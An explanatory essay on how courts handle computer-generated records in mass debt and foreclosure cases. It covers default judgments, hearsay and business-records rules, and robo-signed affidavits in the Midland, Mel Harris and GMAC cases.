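# Automated records as evidence in mass court cases, from robo-signed affidavits to AI agents

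## How a court proves facts, and what it does when nobody answers

Courts and public agencies decide very large numbers of small money claims using records that computers produced. The record may be a credit-card balance from a bank's system, an overpayment that a benefits agency's software calculated, or a cash shortfall on a shop's accounting terminal. An organisation uses the record to demand money, and an official decides the claim, mostly on paper and often within minutes. Deciding very large numbers of similar cases in this way is usually called mass adjudication.

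According to *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026), state courts receive about 98% of civil filings in the United States, with some 13.7 million cases in 2022; the federal district courts receive roughly 284,000 a year. In most of the state cases, the paper reports, an institution with a lawyer (typically a bank, debt buyer, corporate landlord or government agency) faces an individual without one.

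State rules give these defendants notice, a hearing, the chance to present evidence and the possibility of an appeal. Marcus and colleagues argue that millions of them lack the capacity to use these rights, and blame that gap for wrongful evictions and wrongly garnished wages. What these defendants lack can be called contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to learn the basis of a claim, test it and get an error corrected.

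Each American state has its own rules of procedure and evidence, and courts in the same state can differ a good deal in how they apply them. The federal rules bind only federal courts, but most states modelled theirs on the federal text, so it serves as the common reference.

### One debt, from the complaint to the garnished wages

In an invented example, a woman stopped paying her credit card some years ago. The bank wrote the account off as a loss (a "charge-off") and sold it along with thousands of others to a debt buyer, a firm that buys unpaid accounts at a discount and collects them for itself. The debt buyer received a spreadsheet. Her row lists a name, an old address, the last four digits of an account number, a charge-off date and a balance of $2,600. The buyer's own software has since added $400 in a column for interest, so the buyer wants $3,000. To prove its claim in court, it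 has the row and an affidavit, which is a written statement of fact that its signer, here an employee of the buyer, swears is true.

The suit begins with a complaint, the document that sets out the plaintiff's allegations. This one alleges that she held the card and stopped paying, that the debt buyer now owns the account, and that the balance is $3,000. None of this is evidence yet. After filing the complaint, the buyer must arrange service, which means delivering the court papers to the defendant in a legally recognised way. Service gives the court its power over her, but many problems arise at this step. A process server working from an old address, for example, may leave the papers with a stranger. *Default and Default Judgment Practices in the District Courts* (Lee and Cantone, 2024), a study for the federal judiciary's research centre, reports that one federal judge is cautious about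 entering defaults because service is so often the problem.

The defendant commonly has 20 to 30 days from the day of service, depending on the state, to file an answer that admits or denies the allegations. Calling the plaintiff's lawyer to negotiate does not count as an answer. Lee and Cantone cite a federal appeals court that upheld a default judgment against a company that had not filed an answer because it hoped to settle. Individuals without lawyers may not even try to negotiate. *Default Prove-Up Process* (2014), a review by California's Legislative Analyst's Office for the state legislature, found that defendants in collection cases often do not know whether or how to respond, particularly if they never learned that the original lender had sold the debt. Those defendants are being sued by a company they have never heard of.

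If a defendant files nothing, the legal effect of her silence depends on the state. Under the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Supreme Court Rules* (1973), a defendant who does not deny a specific allegation admits it, except for the amount of damage. Tennessee Courts' *Rule 8.04* also treats silence as an admission, but the plaintiff must still prove certain allegations, such as those against a person under a legal disability. Tennessee's exceptions do not include the amount of a debt.

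The debt buyer now asks the court to record the default and then to enter a default judgment, which is a judgment for the plaintiff because the defendant did not respond. Lee and Cantone call this two-step process "confusing". In the first step, a clerk (an administrative officer of the court, not a judge) checks that someone served the defendant properly, that the deadline has passed and that she has filed no answer. In California, once the court approves the request to record the default, she may no longer argue that she does not owe the money, and only the amount remains to be decided.

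Whether a clerk or a judge settles the amount depends on the claim and the court. Under the federal rule, the clerk "must" enter judgment if the plaintiff seeks a "sum certain", or one that arithmetic can make certain, and files an affidavit showing the amount due. California also splits requests between clerks and judges. If a request needs no interpretation of law, a clerk can grant it after confirming the plaintiff's calculations. Unusual requests, and those without supporting documents, go to a judge, to whom the plaintiff must "prove up" the sum. The Legislative Analyst's Office also reported that some California courts sent every request to a judge, and that average processing times ranged from 1 day in one court to 296 in another.

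Federal courts have also moved away from having clerks enter default judgments. In 34 districts, according to Lee and Cantone, all motions for default judgment go to a judge, and in another 18 the clerk's office almost never enters a default judgment. The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules (2025), which drafts changes to federal procedure, has proposed replacing "must" with "may" so that a clerk in doubt can refer the request to the court. The change would not apply to state courts, where defaults are far more common.

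The drafting committee gave clerks the job to save judges time. Lee and Cantone reprint the committee's discussion from November 1935, in which the chairman, former US Attorney General William D. Mitchell, argued that judgment on an affidavit "saves five or ten minutes of the judge's time". Another former Attorney General on the committee, George M. Wickersham, agreed that a judge used no more judgment in such cases than a clerk did, and added that "the defendant retains a remedy", meaning that she can ask the court to reopen the case. That remedy is important because a quick judgment on thin proof does limited harm if the defendant can undo it.

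A debt buyer with a default judgment can get a garnishment order, which requires the debtor's employer to withhold part of her wages and pay it to the creditor, within limits set by federal and state law. It can also pursue her bank account. If the process server went to the wrong house, she may not learn of the lawsuit until money is missing from her pay. She can file a motion to set the judgment aside, but she will need a recognised ground, such as mistake, fraud or a failure of service that left the court without power over her.

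She will also need to act quickly. The federal rule allows one year for motions that allege mistake, new evidence or fraud. Many federal courts had long set no deadline for motions alleging bad service, reasoning that time cannot make a void judgment valid. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that view in *Coney Island Auto Parts Unlimited, Inc. v. Burton* (2026). A bankrupt company had sued Coney Island over $50,000 in allegedly unpaid invoices, mailed it the papers in a way that allegedly broke the service rules, and won a default judgment in 2015. The company's trustee sent a demand letter to Coney Island's chief executive in 2016. Coney Island did not ask a court to vacate the judgment until after a marshal seized money from its bank account in 2021. The lower courts ruled that it had waited too long. The Supreme Court affirmed, holding that even a motion alleging that a judgment is void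 must be made within a "reasonable time".

The ruling is less harsh on the woman in the example than it may look. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that a defendant might reasonably wait until she learns that the plaintiff is trying to collect. It also interpreted only the federal rule, and states set their own limits. But if she received an old demand letter and ignored it as junk mail, her time may have started running then.

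### What a contested trial would require of the row

Now suppose she answers in time and denies everything. The debt buyer must then prove its allegations, and the law of evidence determines what it may use to do so. The definitions below come from the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), the official printing of the federal rules.

Under Rule 602, a witness may testify to a matter only if there is enough evidence to find that the witness has personal knowledge of it. The employee who signed the affidavit can describe how the file arrived from the bank and how the debt buyer stores it. But she never worked at the bank and saw none of the purchases, so she cannot testify from her own knowledge that the defendant failed to pay for them.

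The buyer would rather offer the row itself as evidence, but the rule against hearsay may exclude it. Hearsay is a statement that a person made other than while testifying at the current trial, and that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Rule 802 excludes hearsay unless an exception applies, and the usual justification is that the other side cannot cross-examine a document. If bank staff entered the balance, or the adjustments behind it, the buyer is offering their assertion to prove that the balance is correct. The affidavit is hearsay too, so its signer would have to testify in court, where Rule 602 would limit the testimony to what the signer personally knows.

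A modern business could prove little under those two rules alone, because too many people make its records and they remember too little. Courts can therefore admit such records under the business-records exception, Rule 803(6), which grew out of an old common-law rule for shopkeepers' books. The treatise chapter *§ 33.10 Business Records* quotes the federal drafters' reasons for giving these records some trust: systematic checking, the duty to be accurate, and "regularity and continuity which produce habits of precision". The party offering a record must show that someone with knowledge made it, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event; that the business kept it in the course of its regular activity; and that making such records was a regular practice. A custodian or another qualified witness can establish this in person or by written certification. The opponent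 can still defeat the record by showing that its source or how it was prepared makes it untrustworthy.

Lawyers call that showing the foundation, and the term "business record" tends to obscure the need for it. According to teaching notes at Indiana University, a document is "only a piece of paper until someone lays a foundation". The bank's own ledger would probably pass. The spreadsheet row is more doubtful because somebody extracted it for a sale, perhaps long after the last payment. The buyer can respond that courts have allowed printouts made specially for a lawsuit, as long as the underlying data came from routine business. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Searching & Seizing Computers and Obtaining Electronic Evidence in Criminal Investigation Manual* makes this point for prosecutors. Someone still has to explain how the bank kept the underlying data, though, and courts have differed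 over when one company can vouch for records it took over from another.

There are ways around this difficulty, but each has its own requirements. The bank's custodian could sign a certification under Rule 902(11), and the buyer must then give the defendant written notice and let her inspect both the certification and the record. Or the buyer could offer the row under Rule 1006 as a summary of years of card statements, but it would have to make those statements available to her, and it may never have received them. If the row combines the bank's records with the buyer's own, Rule 805 requires a hearsay exception for each layer.

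Authentication is a separate, lighter requirement. Rule 901 calls for evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that an item is what the party offering it says it is. The witness need not have programmed the computer or even understand how it works; the U.S. Department of Justice manual cites a case in which the head of a bank's consumer loan department authenticated its computerised loan data. Testimony that the row comes from the file the bank sold on a given date might well be enough. That would establish where the row came from, but not whether the bank's figure was right or whether the woman in court is the person named in the first column.

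The $400 of interest raises a different problem, because no person ever stated it. The manual distinguishes records that a computer merely stores, such as a typed memo or bookkeeping entries, from records that a computer generates itself, such as a log of numbers dialled from a telephone. Stored records contain human assertions and can be hearsay, but the hearsay rule does not apply to generated records because they contain no such assertions. In *United States v. Washington*, a 2007 case about impaired driving, a federal appeals court admitted a laboratory machine's printout over a hearsay objection because only a person can make a "statement". Many records are a mixture of both kinds, and the manual's example is a spreadsheet in which a person typed the figures and the program calculated the columns.

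The debt buyer's row is such a mixture. Its name and address are stored human statements, and the interest is machine output. The $2,600 balance is harder to classify, because a card system logs purchases automatically but staff may have entered fees, credits or corrections by hand. The manual classifies "electronic banking records" separately from business transactions "inputted by persons", and the balance could include both.

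Classifying the $400 as machine output removes the hearsay objection but doesn't show that the sum is correct. Nobody can cross-examine software, so the sensible questions are whether the program applied the right rate, from the right date, to the right balance. If the bank's $2,600 was wrong, even a flawless calculation will enlarge the error. One way to address this under Rule 901 is to present evidence that describes a process or system and shows that it produces an accurate result. American rule-makers did not seriously consider whether machine output needs stricter rules of its own until later.

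### Why the protections depend on an objection

Together, these rules could make the debt buyer's case quite difficult, but almost all of them need somebody to invoke them. Under Rule 103 of the House Judiciary Committee text, a party can complain on appeal that a judge wrongly admitted evidence only if the party objected in time and gave the specific ground, unless the ground was obvious from the context. An appeal court may correct a "plain error" that nobody raised, but it has no duty to. The other rules also depend on an opponent, who must show that a business record is untrustworthy, and who receives the notice and inspects the certification. Courts tolerate the low bar for authentication partly because they expect cross-examination to follow.

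If a self-represented defendant tells the judge that the amount looks wrong but doesn't know to object to the row as hearsay, the court may therefore accept it as evidence anyway. A defendant who never answers the lawsuit makes no objections and also admits the allegations, so the debt buyer doesn't have to prove that she held the card or that the debt now belongs to the buyer. To get a judgment from the clerk, the buyer still needs an affidavit of the amount, but nobody will ask the signer how they know it.

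Whether that is fair depends on how one interprets a defendant's silence. Bookman (2025), in *Default Procedures*, writes that courts often rubber-stamp complaints on the implied ground that absent defendants have waived their hearing or in effect conceded the case. Some surely have, and it would be wasteful to hold a trial over every undisputed debt. But a defendant may also be absent because the papers never arrived, because she did not recognise the plaintiff's name or because she could not miss work, and the court's file looks the same in every case. *Default Procedures* concludes that this is a flaw in a system that relies on participation for its fairness. That seems right, at least where the plaintiff's proof is a row of data that it did not create.

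A judge who holds a prove-up hearing can ask for more, and some states now require more from debt buyers at the outset. The ordinary check on a default is narrower. Lee and Cantone reproduce a form that clerks in the federal court for the Central District of California use to mark their reason for refusing to enter a default. It lists ten reasons, including a missing proof of service, a name that does not match the complaint, a deadline that has not expired and an answer already on file. All ten concern the papers, the dates or the status of the case. If the bank had put another customer's $2,600 in her row, a clerk could check the whole list and find no reason to refuse the default.

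## Debt buyers and mass-produced lawsuits, 1990s to 2010

Holland (2014) points out in *Junk Justice* that debt buyers did not yet exist in the early 1970s, when the companies that sued American consumers over unpaid accounts were the original creditors. The total value of the debts that debt buyers bought rose from $6 billion in 1993 to $98 billion in 2013, according to a 2020 report by The Pew Charitable Trusts. Over the same twenty years, debt suits of all kinds in state courts rose from fewer than 1.7 million a year to about 4 million, or from one civil case in nine to almost one in four. Pew's researchers think that debt buyers may have played a significant part in this growth, and that the case totals are probably too low because they leave out debt cases in small claims courts.

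Leading debt buyers collect about half of their revenue through lawsuits, according to Human Rights Watch's *Rubber Stamp Justice* (2016). The largest, Encore Capital, has often filed between 245,000 and 470,000 new suits in a year. Most of the people it pursues know it as Midland Funding.

### From the lender's ledger to the complaint

The recorded balance can be wrong before the lender sells the debt. After a customer stops paying, the lender keeps adding interest and fees until federal banking policy requires it to charge the account off, 180 days after the delinquency. Holland gives the example of a card with $1,000 owing, an interest rate of 29.99% and a monthly late fee of $39. After six months the balance is nearly $1,400. A debt buyer paying 4 cents on the dollar gets this account for $56, and may then sue for $1,400 plus 15% in attorneys' fees, a total of $1,610. The lender's charges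 may all be legitimate, but a buyer that receives only the total can't tell whether the lender charged a late fee twice or failed to credit a payment.

Some lenders may not have known either. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 2013, one speaker relayed reports from former bank employees that their superiors had told them to "go ahead and sign" affidavits verifying debts for which they had no documentation. That year JPMorgan Chase settled with its federal regulator over similar allegations, including that it had no systems to ensure the accuracy of the accounts it sold to debt buyers. The bank neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

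The lender then sells the account as one row in a data file, often under an "as is" contract. Human Rights Watch found that some sellers refuse to warrant that any of the information is accurate, or even that the debts are legally enforceable. If the buyer of such an account later sues, its employee swears to figures that the lender would not guarantee.

In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, examined debt cases in courts and private arbitration and concluded that the system for resolving consumer debt disputes was "broken". It urged states to require more information about the debt in the complaint and to make consumers more likely to defend themselves. In 2013 it published the first empirical study of debt buyers, covering more than 5,000 portfolios with nearly 90 million accounts and a face value of $143 billion. Nine of the largest buyers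 had paid $6.5 billion for them, or about 4.5 cents on the dollar, which is roughly $72 for a $1,600 account.

For this price a buyer typically got the consumer's name, address and the amount owed. It was extremely rare for an account to come with underlying documents, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Sykes v. Mel S. Harris & Associates, LLC* (2015), which cites the FTC's study. At $72 an account, a buyer also had little reason to go back to the bank and pay somebody to read years of statements.

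Details of a debt can get lost when it changes owners, as in Midland's 2008 suit against Andrea Brent, an Ohio woman, over a card balance of $4,516.57. Associates National Bank had issued her card. Citibank succeeded Associates and later sold the account, but the complaint and the affidavit mentioned only Citibank. Brent answered that, as far as she knew, she had never had a Citibank card. The federal judge who later heard her case, Katz (2009), in *Midland Funding LLC v. Andrea L. Brent*, thought it "extremely plausible" that she would doubt the debt. His opinion is inconsistent about whether Midland Funding or an affiliate, Midland Credit Management, bought the account, which matters because a plaintiff has to show that it owns the debt.

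Citibank also supplied no interest rate, so Midland's computer system stored a zero. Midland then demanded 10% in its letters. In its affidavit it claimed 8%, the most that Ohio law allowed without a contractual rate. During the litigation, Midland produced old statements on which Citibank had used 17.4%, and argued that it could have charged more than it did. Katz did not decide whether the demand for 10% had been lawful.

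Dates matter too, because every state limits the time for suing on a debt, from three years in Mississippi to ten in Rhode Island. One wrong date can make an expired claim look current, and the defendant usually has to point out that the claim has expired. According to the affidavit, Brent had made no payment since November 2000, more than seven years before the suit. Contact details also go out of date, and Midland's automatic dialler had been trying a wrong number for Brent. If a buyer resells an account, the next owner inherits these defects and has one more transfer to prove.

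Turning the file into a lawsuit took little human work. At Mel S. Harris and Associates, a New York debt-collection law firm, the director of information technology, Todd Fabacher, had designed a program that selected debts and generated a summons and complaint for each. A lawyer signed them, and the firm sent them in batches of 50 to a process-serving company, which returned an electronic affidavit of service. About 35 days after the reported date of service, the program printed a motion for default judgment and an affidavit supporting the debt.

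The errors Human Rights Watch found in debt buyers' suits closely match the weak points in the data. Companies had sued the wrong people, sued for the wrong amounts, and sued over debts already paid or too old to enforce.

### The man who signed the affidavits

Brent denied the debt and countersued under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a federal law that forbids collectors from using false, deceptive or misleading representations. Midland moved the case to federal court. Because Brent had contested the case, Ivan Jimenez, who signed the affidavit, had to give a deposition (testimony under oath before trial), where her lawyers could ask how he knew what he had sworn.

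Jimenez worked in the department that supported Midland's outside law firms, which could request affidavits through an online system called "You've Got Claims". He took the finished documents from a printer, signed between 200 and 400 of them a day, and sent them by internal mail to a notary who had not seen him sign. Signing 400 in an eight-hour day meant one every 72 seconds. He could check the figures on the computer, but he said the affidavits he checked were "very few and far between".

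He had sworn that he had personal knowledge of Brent's account, that he or people reporting to him had hired the lawyers, and that he knew from "business dealings" with Brent that she was neither a minor nor mentally incapacitated. But he had never had any contact with her, and nobody reported to him. When he signed the affidavit, he did not know it was for a lawsuit.

In August 2009 Katz held that Midland and its affiliate had broken both the federal act and Ohio's consumer protection law by trying to collect a debt with a false affidavit. Under the Ohio law, he also ordered them to stop using false affidavits. The companies had argued that any error was honest because they had relied in good faith on Citibank's data. Katz replied that this might have excused faulty data, but the falsehoods were in the form's own wording, which Midland's in-house lawyers had authorised. The companies had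 described how they verified imported data, but identified no procedure for checking whether the form was true.

He also rejected the idea that the false statements were a technicality. He observed that courts often decide debt cases without hearing from the defendant, relying on the affidavit to determine whether the debt is valid. A judge or defendant will find the debt more believable if the signer claims to know the account personally.

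But the ruling does not establish that Midland had Brent's balance wrong. She offered no evidence of an error, and Katz thought the account information was probably correct, or that Midland honestly believed it was. He added that Midland could easily have used a truthful form that relied on the accuracy of its records instead of on knowledge the witness did not have.

Another Ohio case the following year suggests how little such a form needs to contain. In *Myers v. Asset Acceptance, LLC* (2010), the signer had compared the debtor's name and the amount with a summary of the company's records, and had not claimed personal knowledge. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio found the affidavit neither false nor misleading. This was more honest than Midland's practice, but it helps defendants only modestly, because a comparison with the buyer's own records will catch a typing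 error in the affidavit but not a mistake that was already in the bank's file.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio in *Vassalle v. Midland Funding* (2012), Brent's counterclaim and two related suits grew into a nationwide class action over the form affidavits, and the parties negotiated a settlement. By then it was also public knowledge that mortgage company employees had been signing foreclosure affidavits in much the same way.

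### False service in New York

Monique Sykes and three other New York City residents each had a default judgment against them in a debt suit, and each said that nobody had served them with the papers. In a case that began in 2009, they sued the Mel Harris law firm, the law firm's clients, which were debt-buying subsidiaries of Leucadia National Corporation, and Samserv, a process-serving company. They alleged that the defendants had together run a "default judgment mill".

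To get a default judgment from a New York clerk, a debt buyer needed proof of service and an affidavit of the facts behind the claim. Sykes and the other plaintiffs alleged that both were false. Fabacher, who designed the software, signed the affidavits of fact, swearing to personal knowledge as custodian of the records. He produced them in batches of up to 50 and checked one from each batch against the firm's database. If it matched, he signed the rest without reading them. This check could not have revealed much, since it compared a printout with the database that had produced it. He typically did not receive the original credit agreements and relied on warranties from the seller. The trial judge calculated that he must have issued one affidavit every three minutes throughout the working day.

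The proof of service was also suspect. "Sewer service" is the trade's name for discarding court papers and swearing to have delivered them. The defendants' records contained hundreds of instances in which one process server had supposedly served papers at two or more places at the same time. The plaintiffs also pointed out 2,915 instances in which a server reported a delivery or an attempt dated before the day he received the assignment. Six servers who did most of the work claimed more than 40 visits a day on hundreds of days, although an experienced process server testified that a server was unlikely to make more than 25 a day regularly. A judge had ordered Samserv to produce the logbooks in which its servers recorded their visits, but according to the plaintiffs, it had produced none.

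These patterns become visible only when someone compares thousands of affidavits of service, and it took a federal lawsuit to obtain them. A clerk looking at a single affidavit, or a defendant who managed to get a copy, would have seen a date, an address and a signature, but nothing to show that the server was across town at the time. Samserv served papers in 94,123 of the law firm's cases in New York City Civil Court between January 2007 and January 2011. Leucadia's companies obtained 49,114 default judgments in that court between 2007 and 2010.

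The trial judge found "substantial support" for the allegation of regular sewer service and let the case go forward as a class action. In February 2015 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld that decision by two votes to one. It reasoned that every class member's case raised the same central question of whether Fabacher's claim of personal knowledge was false. It did not decide whether the defendants had committed fraud. In the *Sykes Dissent* (2015), Judge Jacobs objected that service is too individual a matter for a class action, and noted that the plaintiffs did not deny that many class members had received their papers properly. His point about the evidence is fair, because impossible timings prove that some of the affidavits were false but do not identify which of the 49,114 judgments rested on them.

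### How many defendants owed the money

Brent and Sykes concerned particular companies. Holland, who directs a consumer protection clinic at the University of Maryland's law school, studied what happened to debt buyers' suits in general. His sample was 4,400 cases that eleven debt buyers filed in 2009 and 2010 across all 26 of Maryland's District Court jurisdictions. The buyers ranged from large national corporations to small local firms, and each filed more than 1,000 cases a year. He followed the cases until the end of March 2012, when all but 381 had ended.

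The debt buyer won a judgment in almost 7 out of 10 cases, and the average judgment was more than $3,000. Over 99% of these judgments came without a trial. Fewer than 2 in 10 defendants who received a summons filed a notice that they intended to defend, and fewer than 2% of all defendants had a lawyer. Defendants with lawyers did far better than the rest, while those who gave notice and represented themselves fared poorly both in court and in settlements.

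About a quarter of the cases ended in dismissal because nobody had served the defendant. This is somewhat reassuring, since process servers in Maryland were evidently willing to report failure. It also suggests that many addresses in the debt buyers' files were out of date, although some defendants may have been avoiding service.

Default rates elsewhere were similar or higher. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2020 that, in the places with data from the preceding decade, courts had resolved more than 70% of debt suits by default judgment. Among debt buyers' suits, the share was four in five in New York City for cases from 2006 to 2008, 71% in five Colorado counties from 2013 to 2015, and over 80% in Washington State's superior court from 2012 to 2016. But in 2018 only two states published default figures for any of their debt cases, and the places researchers have studied may not be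 typical of the country.

Debt buyers reply that most of the people they sue owe the money, and that a defendant's silence is not evidence of error. After the 2013 study was published, Tomio Narita argued on the trade site insideARM that it contained "absolutely zero evidence" of the widely reported abuses, and no evidence that any debt buyer had used inaccurate information to collect.

Much of this reply is right. A default rate of 70% or 80% is not evidence of how many of the debts were genuine. A defendant who knows she owes money she cannot pay has little reason to lose a day's wages to say so in court, and the presiding judge of the justice courts in Maricopa County, Arizona, has suggested that some defendants give up for that reason. Brooklyn judge Noach Dear's often-repeated estimate that roughly 90% of credit card suits were flawed referred to plaintiffs who could not prove the debt,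 and some of the defendants in those suits may still have owed the money.

But the default rate doesn't show that debt buyers' data were good either, because courts usually enter default judgments without examining the debt. Narita's point has a similar weakness. The Federal Trade Commission had studied what debt buyers paid and what information they received, and it warned only that collectors with too little information "may" pursue the wrong person or the wrong amount. Its study couldn't be expected to find errors that the missing documents would have revealed.

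In a study of more than 165,000 Utah debt cases that ended between 2015 and 2017, 53% of defendants with lawyers won, compared with 19% of those without. Lawyers must account for some of that difference, but people with good defences are also more likely to look for a lawyer. Some of the winners probably owed the money but were sued by a plaintiff that could not prove it. The 53% therefore suggests that many claims would not have survived a challenge, but it is a poor guide to how often debt buyers sued people who owed nothing.

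Measuring directly how many default judgments were wrong would require checking the balance, name and date in a random sample of them against the lenders' original statements. None of the studies described here did this, and it would have been difficult because debt buyers rarely received the statements with the debt. According to Human Rights Watch, settlements with regulators and consumers have forced leading debt buyers to give up tens of thousands of unfounded judgments. That may be a small proportion, since one company could file several hundred thousand suits in a year, but small proportions still matter at this volume. If 70% of 4 million suits a year ended in default and only 1% of those judgments were wrong, there would be 28,000 wrong judgments a year.

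A district court in Michigan began to examine debt buyers' requests to garnish wages more closely, and rejected many of them. It had found errors of thousands of dollars, and requests to collect debts that were invalid or already paid. Credit Acceptance Corporation sued the court, arguing that the clerks had no right to demand supporting documents. The Michigan Supreme Court agreed that the rules gave them no such right. By the time Human Rights Watch published its report in 2016, the district court was again processing such requests quickly, with little or no scrutiny of their contents.

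## Robo-signed foreclosure affidavits, 2009 to 2013

Mortgage companies used bulk affidavits much as debt buyers did, but to foreclose on homes (sell them because the borrowers had stopped paying). In about half of the American states, a lender usually has to go through a court to foreclose. It must prove that it holds a valid mortgage and that the borrower has defaulted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* (2010). It can often prove both with affidavits.

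The original lender has often sold the loan before a foreclosure begins, either to a government-sponsored company such as Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac or to a trust that sells securities to investors. The owner hires a servicer, a company that collects the monthly payments and starts a foreclosure when they stop. Cox (2010), in *Foreclosed Justice*, told the House Judiciary Committee that GMAC Mortgage, part of Ally Financial, was the country's fifth-largest servicer, with 2.4 million loans. Jeffrey Stephan, who led GMAC's "document execution" team in Pennsylvania, signed papers for its foreclosures nationwide. Homeowners' lawyers questioned him under oath for a Florida case in December 2009 and for a Maine case in June 2010.

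### How GMAC made an affidavit

In the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), Stephan said that the outside law firm handling the foreclosure drafted the affidavit, entered the figures and uploaded it to a computer system that GMAC used to communicate with its lawyers. Someone on Stephan's team of 14 printed it. Others filled in the blanks, stamped his name and the title "limited signing officer" on it, and brought it to his cubicle in a folder with many more.

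Stephan then compared the figures with GMAC's loan system, Fiserv, "in general terms". He looked at the principal, interest, late charges, escrow balance (money for taxes and insurance), due date and borrower's name, and at whether he had authority to sign for the company in question. He did not read the other paragraphs, and agreed that he did not know whether they were true. He also did not check that the loan documents mentioned in the affidavit were attached. His staff took the signed pages to a notary, who certified that Stephan had appeared in person and sworn to them, though he had done neither.

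In the *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009), from the Florida case, Stephan estimated that his team brought him 10,000 documents a month. In June 2010 he estimated 6,000 to 8,000, with about 400 new requests arriving each day. The documents included deeds and mortgage transfers as well as affidavits. He testified that an affidavit for summary judgment took him five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, 400 documents would take more than 33 hours. He may have spent less time on the other papers, but to finish 400 in eight hours he would have had to work as fast as Midland's signer did on his busiest days.

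Stephan insisted he checked the figures every time, and if so he did more than some of the debt buyers' signers. But the law firms must have taken their figures from GMAC's records, so his check could not reveal a payment that GMAC had failed to credit. He had never worked in the unit that received payments, and did not know how its staff entered them or how GMAC made sure the entries were right.

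He told the Florida lawyer that his team did not verify the information either, and relied on the outside law firms. Those firms were relying on GMAC. Each side could assume that the other had checked the information, and people who approve court filings drafted by AI face the same risk.

In the Florida case, *GMAC v. Neu*, Stephan signed a different kind of affidavit. GMAC could not find the promissory note, the borrower's signed promise to repay, and Stephan swore that it was lost. He also swore that he had "actual and personal knowledge" of the facts and that a true copy of the note was attached to the complaint, but no copy was attached. When the lawyer read him the claim of personal knowledge, Stephan first confirmed it, then conceded that he had no specific knowledge of the account. Another department had searched for the note, and GMAC later found it.

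### From affidavit to judgment

Affidavits like the one in Maine supported requests for summary judgment, which is judgment without a trial because the parties have no genuine dispute about any important fact. Under Maine's rule, which Cox reprints, the signer must have personal knowledge, be competent to testify, and state only facts that would be admissible at a trial. The affidavit takes the place of a witness. Once the plaintiff has supported its facts this way, the homeowner must respond with specific evidence, not just a denial. So a homeowner can avoid a default judgment by answering the complaint on time and denying everything, but can still lose the house without a trial.

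On August 5, 2009, Stephan signed an affidavit in support of Fannie Mae's case against Nicolle Bradbury of Denmark, Maine. She had borrowed $75,000 in 2003. The affidavit listed $74,343.47 in unpaid principal, and interest and charges brought the total to about $80,000 before legal fees. Stephan swore that the loan records were under his custody and control, that people with knowledge had supplied the information at or near the time of each event, and that GMAC kept the records in the ordinary course of business. These statements repeated the requirements of the business-records exception almost word for word. A judge would reasonably have thought that Stephan knew how GMAC kept its accounts.

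Under a Maine rule change that took effect two days before Stephan signed, a judge could not grant summary judgment in a foreclosure without first determining that the lender had given the required notices and had produced evidence of the note, the mortgage and every transfer. The judge had to do this whether or not the homeowner objected. In January 2010 the court nevertheless granted Fannie Mae judgment on everything except the amount due. Nothing in the papers the judge had to examine showed that Stephan had not read them.

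### How one defended case exposed the others

Bradbury's case stayed open because the amount was still in dispute, so her lawyer, Thomas Cox, could question Stephan. Cox had spent years representing banks and now volunteered for a Maine project that defended homeowners. He estimated that fewer than 6% of the Maine homeowners who needed a lawyer in a foreclosure could get one, and that servicers lost more than 75% of the time when the project's volunteers or legal aid lawyers opposed their motions for summary judgment.

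These are an advocate's estimates, and the lawyers may have seen stronger cases than average. But a servicer that could expect no opposition in 94% of its cases had little reason to change its methods, even if it lost three out of four contested motions. Cox adds that servicers paid their law firms a flat fee per case and paid bonuses to the fastest.

A judge reading one of Stephan's affidavits saw a name, a title, exact figures and a notary's certificate. As the Congressional Research Service observed, errors are rarely evident from reading such a document, and courts have no means of inspecting a servicer's books. To find out what Stephan had done before signing, somebody had to question him under oath. A defendant can do this during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses. But she has to be contesting the case, and in practice she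 needs a lawyer.

When Cox, Bradbury's lawyer, asked whether anyone on the team verified an affidavit's contents before Stephan received it, a lawyer for GMAC and Fannie Mae told Stephan not to answer, saying that the preparation of the document was privileged. Cox then read out what Stephan had told the Neus' lawyer in Florida six months earlier, that his employees did not go into the system and verify the information. Stephan confirmed it.

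GMAC's lawyers seem to have recognised the danger. At the start of the deposition, they asked Cox to agree to use the transcript only in Bradbury's case. He refused, and sent copies to lawyers who were defending other GMAC foreclosures. GMAC then accused him of "malicious dissemination" and asked the court to penalise him and make him retrieve the copies. The court rejected the request in September 2010.

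That ruling mattered because an earlier exposure of the same practice had stayed within one case. In January 2006, a Florida lawyer questioned Margie Kwiatanowski, another GMAC signing officer. She admitted that she had not reviewed the records she had sworn to reviewing and had not signed in front of the notary. The judge found that GMAC had submitted false testimony, struck the affidavits, awarded the homeowners legal fees and demanded written confirmation that the company had changed its procedures. In June 2006, GMAC's legal staff filed a directive telling signers to read and understand each document and to sign only in the notary's presence.

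By December 2009 Stephan was reporting to Kwiatanowski. When a homeowner in Maine cited the 2006 order, GMAC replied that the order applied only to loans in Florida. That was true, but it hardly explains why GMAC kept using a procedure that a judge had already found to produce false testimony.

### What judges did

GMAC did not deny that Stephan's procedure was wrong. In another Maine case it argued that rushed procedures, "however improper", were not the same as bad faith. But the judge in Bradbury's case found that the affidavit had been made in bad faith, withdrew the summary judgment and ordered the other side to pay her resulting legal costs.

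Under the Maine rule, a judge who finds bad faith must order payment of those expenses, and may also hold the party or its lawyer in contempt. The judge ordered only the expenses, and Bradbury appealed. In December 2011 Maine's highest court condemned the practice as reprehensible but upheld the decision, because the trial judge had discretion over contempt. An order to pay one homeowner's costs is a weak deterrent for a company with 2.4 million loans, particularly when so few homeowners can ask for one.

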